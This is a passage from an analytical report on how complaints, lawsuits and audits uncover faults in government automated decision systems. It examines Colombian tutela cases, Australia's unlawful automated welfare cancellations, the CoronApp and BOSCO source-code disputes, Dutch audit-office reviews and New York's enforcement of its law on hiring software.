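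It is doubtful how much of this counts as an automated decision. The Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación's *Amparo en revisión 110/2017* (2017) describes a March 2015 letter in which officials told the taxpayer that they had asked another office to cancel his certificate. This suggests that people made the decision and a computer system carried it out. Software may have selected him initially, but the letter does not show this. The certificate cases are therefore better evidence of how quickly courts protect people than of errors in government AI.

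### Australia's automatic benefit cancellations

Australia has no equivalent of the tutela, and the failure of its Targeted Compliance Framework was discovered without a constitutional complaint. The framework gives demerit points to unemployed people who do not meet conditions such as attending appointments or applying for jobs. People with enough points can have their payments suspended, reduced or cancelled, as InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* explains. The software appears to follow fixed rules.

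Officials once had to cancel or reduce payments after persistent failures. A law passed in 2022, after the scandal over Robodebt's automated welfare debts, required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first. But the computer system continued as before, automatically ending payments to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the news agency AAP.

Two accounts of how the investigation began differ slightly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* traces it to 27 November 2024, when staff from the employment department briefed the Ombudsman's office about cancellations that might be unlawful. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy group, raised its concerns nine days later, on 6 December, and presented the investigation as a response to its own complaint. ACOSS (2025) added that it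 had opposed the framework since 2018.

The department probably knew before that, since the last of the 964 cancellations dates from July. ACOSS's *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025) says the Ombudsman found that the government took too long to act on advice that the decisions were unlawful. The earliest known warning was therefore apparently internal legal advice, although what prompted it is unclear. ACOSS's objections from 2018 could not have identified this fault, because the law had not yet changed.

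The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened the investigation on 4 February 2025 and later widened it, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation*. DEWR's internal minute, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), records that the department had a chance to respond to a draft by 21 July. The final report followed on 6 August. According to Austaxpolicy's summary, it concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. The detection delay was about 40 months measured to the final report, and more than two and a half years measured to the staff briefing.

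The department had also failed to build a safeguard that the law required for automated decisions. A separate group of 45 people had lost payments automatically under another section of the law, and the department paused those cancellations in September 2024. In its media release, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged all agencies to keep checking that their automated decisions comply with the law.

DEWR accepted all the recommendations, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). In December, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which examined how the agencies were making amends and how they supervised the employment service providers whose decisions affect jobseekers. DEWR also accepted the recommendations addressed to it in this report, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s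 report* (2025).

DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* also refers to findings from legal and assurance reviews. The department oversaw these reviews itself, so they are less independent than the Ombudsman's work. Under its compensation plan, the department considers each person's circumstances, including whether they still needed income support when their payment ended. This affects how errors are counted, because all 964 decisions were unlawful in the way the system made them, but a proper decision might have ended some of the payments anyway.

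### Do penalties produce better signals?

A penalty gives its target something concrete to complain about, which a silently withheld benefit often does not. A jobseeker whose payment stops knows within weeks, but Flor, the mother in Puerto Colombia, could not have known from her bank account that a filter had removed her family from a list. If the notice of a camera fine never arrives, the fine can also go unnoticed until the car's owner checks the register or tries to sell the car.

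But people can notice a penalty without knowing that it is faulty. The Australian jobseekers could tell that their money had stopped, but few would have known that a person was supposed to consider their situation first. If one in 200 of the 964 had complained and judges had recognised the fault in one in ten complaints, the chance of discovering it would have been about 38%. If one in ten had complained because they were shocked at losing their income, discovery would have been almost certain. Nobody knows which complaint rate is closer to the truth.

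An auditor would have had an easier task, because the fault affected every one of these cancellations. Anyone who knew the new law could have found it from a single file by asking who had made the decision. A judge hearing a tutela could have asked the agency the same question, but judges do not always do so. The first judge in Flor's case instead accepted the agency's account of its own procedure.

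Penalties also attract weaker complaints. A driver who was speeding has a reason to deny receiving the ticket, and Medellín's traffic office told the local judge in the 2015 tutela that people commonly avoid notices. People who do not qualify for a withheld benefit face a similar temptation, so it is not obvious which kind of complaint is more reliable.

The record can't settle the matter because it has no figures for how many camera fines were wrong or how many wrongly fined owners filed a tutela, and the Australian case had no comparable complaint procedure. For a fair test, a researcher could draw random penalty and benefit files from one agency that handles both, then count how many of the people with a confirmed error in each group had complained.

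## Studies of many cases: how much depends on access to evidence

In the Colombian welfare and traffic cases, the claimants usually had only their own papers, and the agencies held everything else. Flor learned why her family had lost its place only because the Constitutional Court questioned the department. Evidence access, a claimant's ability to see the data, outputs or logic behind a decision, may therefore strongly affect which complaints succeed. Researchers have looked for this effect in collections of disputes from different countries, though lawyers, campaigners or government agencies brought most of them.

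### A survey of 168 cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Stewart reviewed about 800 results from two legal databases, then added enforcement actions by US agencies and disputes that scholars, journalists and campaign groups had already described. He included a dispute if an algorithm played a material role in a decision that harmed identified people or groups, and someone had contested the decision through a legal, regulatory or formal administrative channel.

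Claimants had full access if they obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they saw outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate data. A claim counted as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, an injunction, or a formal finding against the defendant.

| Evidence access | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
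|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Claimants with some access to evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without any won one of 11. All six cases that failed despite full access were lawsuits against online platforms, which US law largely protects from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes that claimants must first obtain evidence, and the law must then recognise their claim.

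He also recorded how well each organisation had explained its decision. Among claimants with access, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. Four claimants received a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost. Stewart argues that a person told their risk score was 0.73 cannot check whether that score is right. The mother and son in Bogotá had this problem with their C9 classification.

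### Why the gap does not measure the effect of access

Stewart does not claim that access causes success, and his sample could not support that claim. It consists largely of disputes that somebody had already noticed. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never file. Claimants who obtain the records and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it is recorded as a loss. A judge may also order disclosure because the claim is strong, in which case that strength explains both the access and the win. These are versions of the selection effects that Priest and Klein described for trials.

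Some claimants had no access to evidence because they lost early. Stewart's case list attributes three of these losses to arbitration clauses in disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. In two more, a campaign group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, which took no action. Better evidence might not have helped any of these claimants, because nobody got as far as weighing the evidence.

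Another problem is that Stewart classified every case himself. He recoded 50 of them after two weeks and reached the same result on access in 47, but this only measures his own consistency. A second coder might have disagreed with him often, particularly about borderline cases. In those, he recorded partial access if the claimants made specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Specific claims are more likely to win even without access, so this rule puts some cases in the access group because they were already strong.

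His totals also conflict. The main results include 11 resolved cases without access, another table has 13, and the full case list has 14. According to the text, three losing claimants had access, but the list records all three as having none. The gap is large whichever total is used, since one win in 14 is still only 7%, but the conflicts are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

Finally, 48 cases were unresolved, including 17 of the 28 without access. If all 17 succeeded and all 31 pending cases with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but the final gap could be anywhere from 8 percentage points to about 90. A pending case also changes group if the claimant later obtains the records, so the group without access will tend to keep the cases that ended early.

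### The 30 government benefits cases

The database mixes public agencies with employers, landlords, insurers and social media companies. Stewart lists 30 cases under government benefits, and seven are unresolved. Claimants with access won all 20 of their resolved cases, and those without access won one of three. If access made no difference, both losses would fall among those three cases only about 1% of the time, but these cases have the same selection problems as the full sample.

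The three cases are also poor tests of how much access to evidence matters. In the challenge to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, the main dispute was whether the system was constitutional. Another case was a failed administrative challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system. The successful one came from California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

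Many of the 30 cases have little to do with benefits. They include a British tool for sorting visa applications, the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, two judgments about the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, and a dispute between the state of Indiana and its contractor, IBM. Another is a comptroller's audit of how New York City enforced its law on hiring software. Stewart counts this audit as a successful contestation, so his success rates are not suitable for comparing complaints with audits.

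None of the 30 cases is from Colombia. The only Colombian case in the whole database concerns surveillance by Teleperformance, a private call-centre company. The survey therefore provides no direct evidence on whether more access would help a Colombian complainant, whose judge has ten days to rule.

### How institutions respond to complaints

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) looks at how disputes develop. The researchers found 87 candidate cases in an AI incident database, earlier studies and news reports, and kept 43, stopping when further cases added nothing new to their categories. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coder and checker disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found more documents. This is better than relying on one coder, but the researchers chose well-documented cases for their variety,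 so the study cannot show how common any response is. The sample also includes employee boycotts and local campaigns against data centres.

They found that institutions responded in six ways: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, trying to restrict who could complain and where, defending the algorithm, keeping information secret, or making limited and late concessions. The last response matters most for finding system faults. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home-care hours for many people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a review of the whole system. A complaint can therefore succeed for one person while reducing the pressure to find the cause.

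Access to evidence was only one of several things that mattered. Disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious, someone was clearly responsible and the institution had an easy alternative. For example, the British government dropped its grading algorithm the same year students protested, because it could easily replace the results.

For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian litigators, policy advocates and scholars about public interest lawsuits over automated decisions. They recruited people through their own contacts and then through participants' recommendations. Each interview lasted an hour, and participants could edit their transcripts. Almost all participants saw some role for litigation, and the litigators were the most positive. Kate Bower, who then worked for the consumer group CHOICE, called litigation "the last stop"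 after other forms of advocacy had failed.

Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal that reviewed government decisions, pointed out that Australian courts can review whether a government decision was lawful, but not whether it was right on its merits. If a register contains the wrong score for a family, a lawful procedure can still produce a wrong refusal. A tutela judge can examine the facts more freely, although the judges in the Colombian welfare cases mostly accepted the agency's version.

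Fraser and Stardust also found that litigators need information throughout a dispute, more funding, and networks for sharing what they learn. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced people find difficult, but weak evidence of how often lawsuits reveal errors, because the sample was small, came from one professional circle, and was made up of people who work on these problems rather than people chosen because a system had harmed them. The study's main example is Robodebt, where a class action achieved what earlier warnings had not.

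Courts can order an agency to hand over records, but usually only after someone has filed a case. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, describe why many people in the United States never get that far. Documentation is missing, claimants struggle to show they have the right to sue, and the two sides dispute expert evidence. Someone rejected by a program may not know a program was involved, and so has no reason to ask for its records.

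### An Idaho formula that experts could examine

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows what disclosure can add. Idaho used a formula to set individual Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. After the state cut some of these budgets, recipients sued in federal court, and the case became a class action. Pi and colleagues report that the state claimed the formula was a trade secret. The lawsuit forced the state to disclose it, and the plaintiffs' experts could then examine how the state had built it.

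The formula predicted each person's needs from past records. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs, the state had thrown out about two thirds of those records because of entry errors and implausible data. The formula was therefore based on only about a third of the records, which may not have been representative. In 2016 the court held that the state had violated the plaintiffs' right to due process.

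A person whose budget had fallen could see the cut and might suspect it was wrong, but could not have discovered the discarded records from a budget letter. An auditor who only compared individual budgets with the formula would also have missed the discarded records, because the program could apply a badly built formula correctly. Finding the fault required examining the data from which the state had derived the formula. The complaint led the experts to examine that data, and the disclosure gave them access to it.

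As well as using the statistics, the plaintiffs argued that the state's refusal to disclose the formula had denied them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts, a point that Pi and colleagues stress. A court can accept that argument without deciding which formula would be accurate. The plaintiffs won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully introduced it when Pi and colleagues wrote.

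### The tutela over CoronApp

The best-known Colombian case about access concerned CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app. People used it to report symptoms, and it could track their location and contact with infected people, but it had not been used to refuse anyone anything. On 6 August 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the National Digital Agency for the app's source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer to carry out. The agency refused twice, and he filed a tutela on 11 December. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025) describes what followed.

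A judge rejected the claim on 18 January 2021, reasoning that the matter was technical and called for caution. An appeal court agreed on 25 February. The Constitutional Court selected the case in June 2021 but did not rule until 26 February 2025, 1,538 days after the claimant filed. The health ministry had replaced the app with Minsalud Digital at the end of 2021, more than three years before the ruling.

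The Court held that the authorities had violated Upegui Mejía's right of access to public information. According to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency* (2025), the Court ordered them to disclose the code. It also criticised the earlier judges for treating technical doubt as a reason for secrecy, when the law requires judges to resolve such doubt in favour of disclosure. Upegui Mejía was unusually well prepared. His complaint cited two constitutional precedents and at least six articles of the transparency law, which few people could do without help.

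The ruling did not identify an error in how the app traced infections. But the tutela had already led the agency to admit to the judge, on 16 December 2020, five days after he filed, that the app still had vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. The app then had about 13.5 million downloads and 3.8 million active users. The agency gave the vulnerabilities as a reason to keep the code secret and said it was working on better security. The first two courts accepted this argument and rejected the claim, so neither ordered the agency to fix the vulnerabilities by a certain date.

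### The arguments for keeping code secret

The authorities' weakest argument was that publication would reveal personal data. Upegui Mejía had asked for the code, not the users' records, and technical staff at the appeal court confirmed that the code contained no personal data.

The security argument was better. The same technical staff warned that publishing the code could help someone find unknown or unfixed flaws and perhaps use them to reach the data. If a program that protects the health records of millions of people has known flaws, there is a good case for fixing them before publishing the code. The agency's proposal to wait until the app was finished had a much weaker case, because programmers constantly update a working app and may never finish it.

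The Constitutional Court noted that the authorities could protect the databases separately, with passwords and access controls. It also cited a European study in which 25 of 27 national contact-tracing apps were open source. Those examples show that governments can publish this kind of code, but not that CoronApp's was ready to publish in December 2020. The authorities lost because Colombian law required them to show that disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm that outweighed the public interest, and they had only listed possible harms.

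A public institution owned the copyright, and the Android version derived from software under an open licence, although less than 6% of the original code remained. A ban on commercial copying can protect copyright and still let people read the code. A private supplier's trade secrets are harder to dismiss as a reason for withholding code, because competitors could benefit from them. The Court accepted that a meaningful explanation will sometimes be more suitable than the full code.

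Agencies also argue that people who know the rules will manipulate them. The Court replied that a robust system should withstand manipulation, and that knowing the rules can encourage good behaviour, such as paying taxes on time to improve a credit score. This is convincing for a pension or a housing subsidy, where claimants should know the criteria anyway, but less so for fraud detection, because a fraudster who knows what triggers an inspection can avoid it. Stewart proposes that licensed representatives examine such systems on behalf of the people affected, without telling them the details.

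### BOSCO and the slower route in Spain

Spain's courts faced a similar dispute over BOSCO, a program with fixed rules that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for government transparency, asked for the source code in 2018. The national transparency authority gave it technical documents but not the code, so Civio sued in the ordinary administrative courts. It lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2024, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in September 2025.

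Civio waited about seven years from its request to the final ruling, and Upegui Mejía, who used a tutela, waited about four and a half. In both countries, the lower courts accepted security arguments that the highest court later rejected. Civio also had to pay for a long lawsuit, but it won access to a program that was still in use, so an error in the code could still affect people applying for the discount.

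Civio had also reported, before it won access to the code, that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified, including some widowed pensioners. Technical documents and a few real refusals can be enough to reveal faults in a program with fixed rules, because an outsider can compare its rules with the law. That comparison would be much harder with a trained model.

### The transparency directive of 2025

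The Constitutional Court's ruling on CoronApp also contained a structural order giving several public bodies six months from notification to write minimum transparency standards for the state's automated systems. In August, the digital rights group Karisma responded to a draft in its *Comentarios* (2025). On 30 September, the Procuraduría General de la Nación (the inspector general's office) and the Defensoría del Pueblo (the ombudsman's office) issued the standards as *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025).

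The directive covers systems that use AI and most software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules. Agencies must publish each system's name, purpose, developer and types of data, along with a contact for objections, and update this information every year. For systems that allocate benefits, predict fraud or build profiles of people, they must publish more, including a general description of the decision criteria, the main findings of an impact analysis done before launch, and the steps taken to reduce risks. Audits after launch are optional.

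A claimant could use this information to work out what to ask a judge. But a general description might not have helped Flor, because the Department for Social Prosperity treated its filter on identity documents as an operational decision and could have left it out of a summary of the main criteria. The directive also excludes systems for administrative management and payment, so an agency could argue that a program that prepares payment lists is exempt.

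People can ask for the source code, but the agency may provide a meaningful explanation in plain language instead. If it hands over the code, the recipient must sign an undertaking that bars using it commercially or to cause harm and restricts reproducing and distributing it. The wording seems aimed at plagiarism, but an agency could read it as preventing a claimant from passing the code to an independent expert. An agency can take up to 30 days to answer a consultation about a system, while a judge has ten days to decide a tutela, so a claimant would often need to ask well before filing.

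Every public body must also complete an annual survey of its systems, and the directive schedules publication of the combined results for early March each year. A complete list would help auditors choose what to examine and help analysts count complaints by program. *Diagnostico sobre la Contratacion Publica de Soluciones Tecnologicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (July 2026), a study of AI procurement by the state purchasing agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, lists the directive among the instruments for introducing AI in the public sector. This is evidence that officials know about the directive, but not that agencies comply with it.

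### Testing a decision without seeing the code

If Stewart is right that an explanation cannot replace evidence, the directive's choice between code and explanation leaves a gap. He proposes a right to test the system. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a separate copy of the program, change some of the inputs and see whether the result changed. He suggests a limit of 50 tests, to make it hard to map the whole system. In his invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

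Nobody appears to have tried this with benefits claimants, but it would suit some of the Colombian cases well. The mother and son in Bogotá could have entered a lower rent and seen whether they moved out of C9. Flor could have changed the type of her son's identity document and seen whether her family returned to the list, but she would first have had to suspect that the document type mattered. Stewart proposes to solve that problem with a standard set of tests that runs automatically on request. These tests would probably still have missed the fault in Idaho, because a formula built on bad data can respond to every change as its designers intended.

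## Audit reports: what inspectors found without waiting for complaints

Claimants in Idaho, Spain and Colombia had to go to court to see how a program worked, whereas a national audit office can normally get this information by asking. Auditors can therefore find faults that complaints are unlikely to reveal. But most of the faults in recent audit reports are missing safeguards, and the auditors rarely established whether a system had made wrong decisions.

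### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is a national audit office and does not hear cases. The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the auditors wrote one and introduced it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The report also advised the government to take more account of questions from concerned citizens.

Sixteen months later, in May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, which applied the list to nine algorithms. The auditors chose systems that were in use, had a large impact on people or businesses, and posed a high risk if an agency used them carelessly. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex systems.

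| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Passed |
| Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | Failed on IT controls |
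| Benefits department | Awards housing benefit | Failed on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed on IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national has already registered | Failed on several counts, including unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
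| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including no way to verify the results |

None of the six organisations that failed knew which members of staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

The auditors deliberately chose risky algorithms, so the failure rate of six in nine cannot be applied to Dutch government algorithms as a whole. The six programs that failed also did not necessarily make wrong decisions. Weak controls could let someone with improper access corrupt a pension record, but they are not evidence that anyone did. The identity office could not check for itself whether its program judged photographs correctly, and the auditors thought this could lead to discrimination. To learn whether the program treated some faces worse than others, someone would have had to run a varied set of photographs through it.

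Passing an audit is also limited evidence that a system works properly. The collection agency's algorithm can link every number plate to the right address and still send a fine to an owner who was not driving, as in the Colombian camera cases.

The state secretary for digitisation acted at once and planned to report to parliament before the summer. The police and the migration service were less willing. The Netherlands Court of Audit called their response "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off a program that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of misuse.

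### How much AI the government uses

An auditor who picks risky systems from a list will miss any that the list omits. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations for an inventory of their AI and interviewed 11 of them in depth (Netherlands Court of Audit presentation, 2024). The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counts 167 experiments and 141 systems that had ended, and DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) gives 120 in regular use.

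Only 5% of the 433 systems, about 22, appeared in the public Algorithm Register. This gap overstates how much risky AI was hidden, since about two thirds of the systems mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text. Other results are more worrying. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, nobody knew whether they worked as well as expected, sometimes because nobody had set a goal in advance, which makes it hard for an auditor to say whether a system has failed.

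The inventory depended on what the organisations chose to report, and they rated most of their systems as minimal risk. They had a reason to make their systems look harmless because, as the Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out, a system labelled low-risk does not have to meet the strict requirements of the European Union's AI Act.

New York City has a similar problem. State auditors criticised it in August 2026 for relying on city agencies to report their own AI tools, according to the news outlet City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may have become more open or bought more software, but neither would show that the list is complete. Colombia's 2025 transparency directive also relies on a survey that agencies fill in themselves.

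### Inside two working systems

In May 2026 the Dutch auditors published examinations of two systems in daily use. The first was a set of risk profiles that Customs uses to decide which shipments of military goods, and civilian goods with military uses, to inspect. Each profile checks details in a customs declaration, such as the type of goods and the countries of the sender and receiver. The profiles are fairly simple and do not learn from data.

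For its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer tested whether Customs controlled 50 risks and looked at what some of the profiles had produced. Most of the profiles it examined closely had selected one shipment or none in 2024. Another had the wrong settings, which caused all but one of its selections, and the one remaining inspection found nothing. A further profile had selected 31 shipments, and Customs said some of these selections were justified.

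The wrong settings are an actual malfunction, which is rare in these reports. The official finding came at least 16 months after the first wrong selection, while the tutelas against court rulings took weeks. But it is hard to imagine who would have complained. A trader whose goods were held up would not know which profile had selected them, and nobody would complain about a dangerous shipment that passed unchecked.

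The auditors could not say whether the profiles were effective overall. When Customs evaluated them, it mainly counted selections and inspections and did not look at what the inspectors had found. It also met none of the auditors' standards for managing the IT, so an unauthorised person might change a profile without leaving a trace. The auditors called on the minister to improve the profiles and better control their risks.

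The second system, iTrechter, helps the police choose which vehicles to stop. Cameras on main roads read the number plate of every passing vehicle, and the program looks for patterns that match profiles of criminal behaviour. Officers decide whether to follow up a match, and a match alone does not entitle them to use their powers.

This system did better. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the Algemene Rekenkamer's audit of the justice ministry, found that the police controlled most of the 48 risks well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires, and the software, which they had wanted to replace for five years, was so old that it might fail beyond repair.

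Parliament's digital affairs committee then asked the auditors for details. About half of the profiles the auditors had examined did not explicitly justify the need for the personal data, according to the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can happen when a profile describes innocent behaviour that is more common in one group. Officers do try to adjust a profile if they notice this, but the team the auditors studied did not record what its matches led to, so it had little information that could reveal the problem.

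For the same reason, the auditors could not work out how many matches had led the police to stop a car, or how often the police then found a crime. The auditors had better access to records than any driver, but nobody had recorded this information. To find out, they would have had to follow a sample of matches themselves. A driver stopped for no good reason could complain about the officer, but would probably not know that a program had picked out the car.

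In 2021 Rotterdam's audit office warned that a model that scored people's risk of welfare fraud might be using gender and neighbourhood, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. When a member of parliament asked about local governments' use of algorithms, the interior minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because she considered this the municipalities' responsibility. But only a few local audit offices study AI, and only occasionally, according to the Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024).

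### New York's law on hiring software

An audit in New York allows a more direct comparison between complaints and inspections, though it mostly concerns private companies. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They must have the tool tested for bias, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool before using it.

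The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source for the number.

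The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 problems that the department had missed. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the same figures and calls the 17 problems instances of potential non-compliance. They are therefore suspected violations, and several could come from one company.

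The figure of two counts complaints, and nobody has said whether they were justified, so it can't be compared directly with the 17 suspected problems from the audit. The figures of 17 and one are easier to compare because they come from two inspections of the same companies. If all 17 suspicions are correct, the department recognised one problem in 18 when it had the material in front of it. An inspection can miss nearly everything if the officials don't know what to look for or don't look hard.

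The city also made it hard to complain, which helps explain the low number of complaints. When state auditors made 12 test calls to the city's telephone line, nine never reached the department. The department had also given the public unclear instructions on how to complain, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Better telephone staff would have solved only part of the problem, because job applicants often do not know that software has screened them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The New York record is therefore good evidence against relying on complaints about a hidden tool, but weak evidence about complaints from people who know they have lost a benefit or been fined.

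The auditors' method also had a gap, because a review of published bias tests cannot find an employer that uses a tool and publishes nothing. Gerchick et al. (2025) gathered all the public bias tests they knew of in early November 2024 and found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the other companies may not use a tool that the law covers, so a missing test is not necessarily a violation. The required test compares outcomes only by race and gender, so a tool that rejected good candidates at random could pass.

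The Comptroller called the city's enforcement system "ineffective" and made 13 recommendations. The department promised to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### What an algorithm register leaves out

An auditor, a judge or a claimant who wants to know what a government program does may start with its entry in a public register. In August 2026, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues examined how much such an entry reveals (*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*). They studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which listed 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones. They chose Avola, a program with fixed rules that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare, and worked with four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

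The entry named the data and the legal articles behind Avola, described how to complain, and stressed that a caseworker makes the final decision. It also stated that the city had assessed the program's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but did not give the results, the date, the people involved or the version of the software. The participants from civil society also pointed out that the entry did not show how much time or freedom caseworkers had to disagree with the program.

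City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which mentioned legal tests before launch but did not describe them. The answer to a question about which measures the city had used to evaluate Avola's errors was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An outsider who knew only that the assessment existed might reasonably have assumed that someone had measured the error rate.

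The city sends each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the file. De Troya and colleagues thought it possible that nobody looked for patterns across complaints, so the developer might never learn of a repeated error. The city could then miss the fault even if people could complain freely and many did.

This small study of one program found no evidence of rights violations. The failures it describes are scenarios the researchers derived from a map of the system, so it does not show how often Avola goes wrong. It is much better evidence of what the entry omitted, because the researchers could compare the entry with the internal document. They also cite research suggesting that registers can be useful inside an organisation, since staff who fill one in have to list their systems and think about the risks. They report that Rotterdam's audit office concluded in 2024 that it was unclear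 whom that city's register was supposed to inform.

Grouping algorithms in a public register can hide detail. Dutch Customs has hundreds of profiles for military and related goods but presents them to the public as a single algorithm, so a reader could not tell from that label that one profile had the wrong settings. Some of this secrecy is justified, as it is in fraud detection, and the auditors also withheld the details.

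### Long intervals and slow repairs

Audits take time, and auditors can examine only a few systems at once. The 2022 audit covered nine, including some programs that were not AI. At nine a year, auditors would need more than 13 years to examine the 120 AI systems that Dutch organisations had in regular use in 2024.

Audits on a fixed schedule can bring failures to light years after they begin. Dutch law requires outside auditors to check every four years how Customs handles police data, which is a matter of data protection and not AI as such. Parliament received the results for 2021 to 2024 on 12 May 2026, in a letter titled *Auditrapport ADR Douane WPG* (2026). The auditors found that Customs had not fully met the legal requirements. If a breach began in January 2021, parliament learned of it more than five years later.

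An agency can also leave a known fault in place. In its audit for 2024, the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch audit office, criticised the risks of an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") at the benefits service and expected the minister to control them better during 2025. A year later, it reported that the service had drawn up a plan but that the work would need attention for years. This is some progress, and replacing old IT is slow even when everyone agrees it is necessary. But an audit office cannot enforce its advice the way a tutela judge can enforce a ruling.

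The Algorithm Register has also filled slowly. In August 2025, ten months after the auditors reported the 5% figure, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that progress in registering AI systems was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

### Errors that nobody would have reported

Despite these weaknesses, audits are still better than complaints at finding faults that nobody notices or wants to report. When a police program marks a neighbourhood as high-risk, the residents receive no letter about it. A pensioner cannot tell that too many officials have access to her file.

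People who are overpaid housing benefit tend to keep quiet about it. The Dutch program pays automatically if an application appears to meet all the conditions, and otherwise passes it to an official. In 2025 the benefits service paid 5.8 billion euros in housing benefit. Errors and uncertainties exceeded the permitted limit by 214.6 million euros, partly because the service lacked independent data to check applications from private tenants. An uncertainty is a payment that the service could not show to be correct, so the true overpayment may be much smaller, and the figure does not show how much of it the program caused. Even so, complaints from tenants would have revealed hardly any of the overpayment.

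The argument is weaker when auditors examine only the controls. The 2022 audit showed that the police had not checked whether their forecasting program sent too many patrols to some neighbourhoods. That finding gave the police a reason to check, but residents could not learn from it whether they had been treated unfairly.

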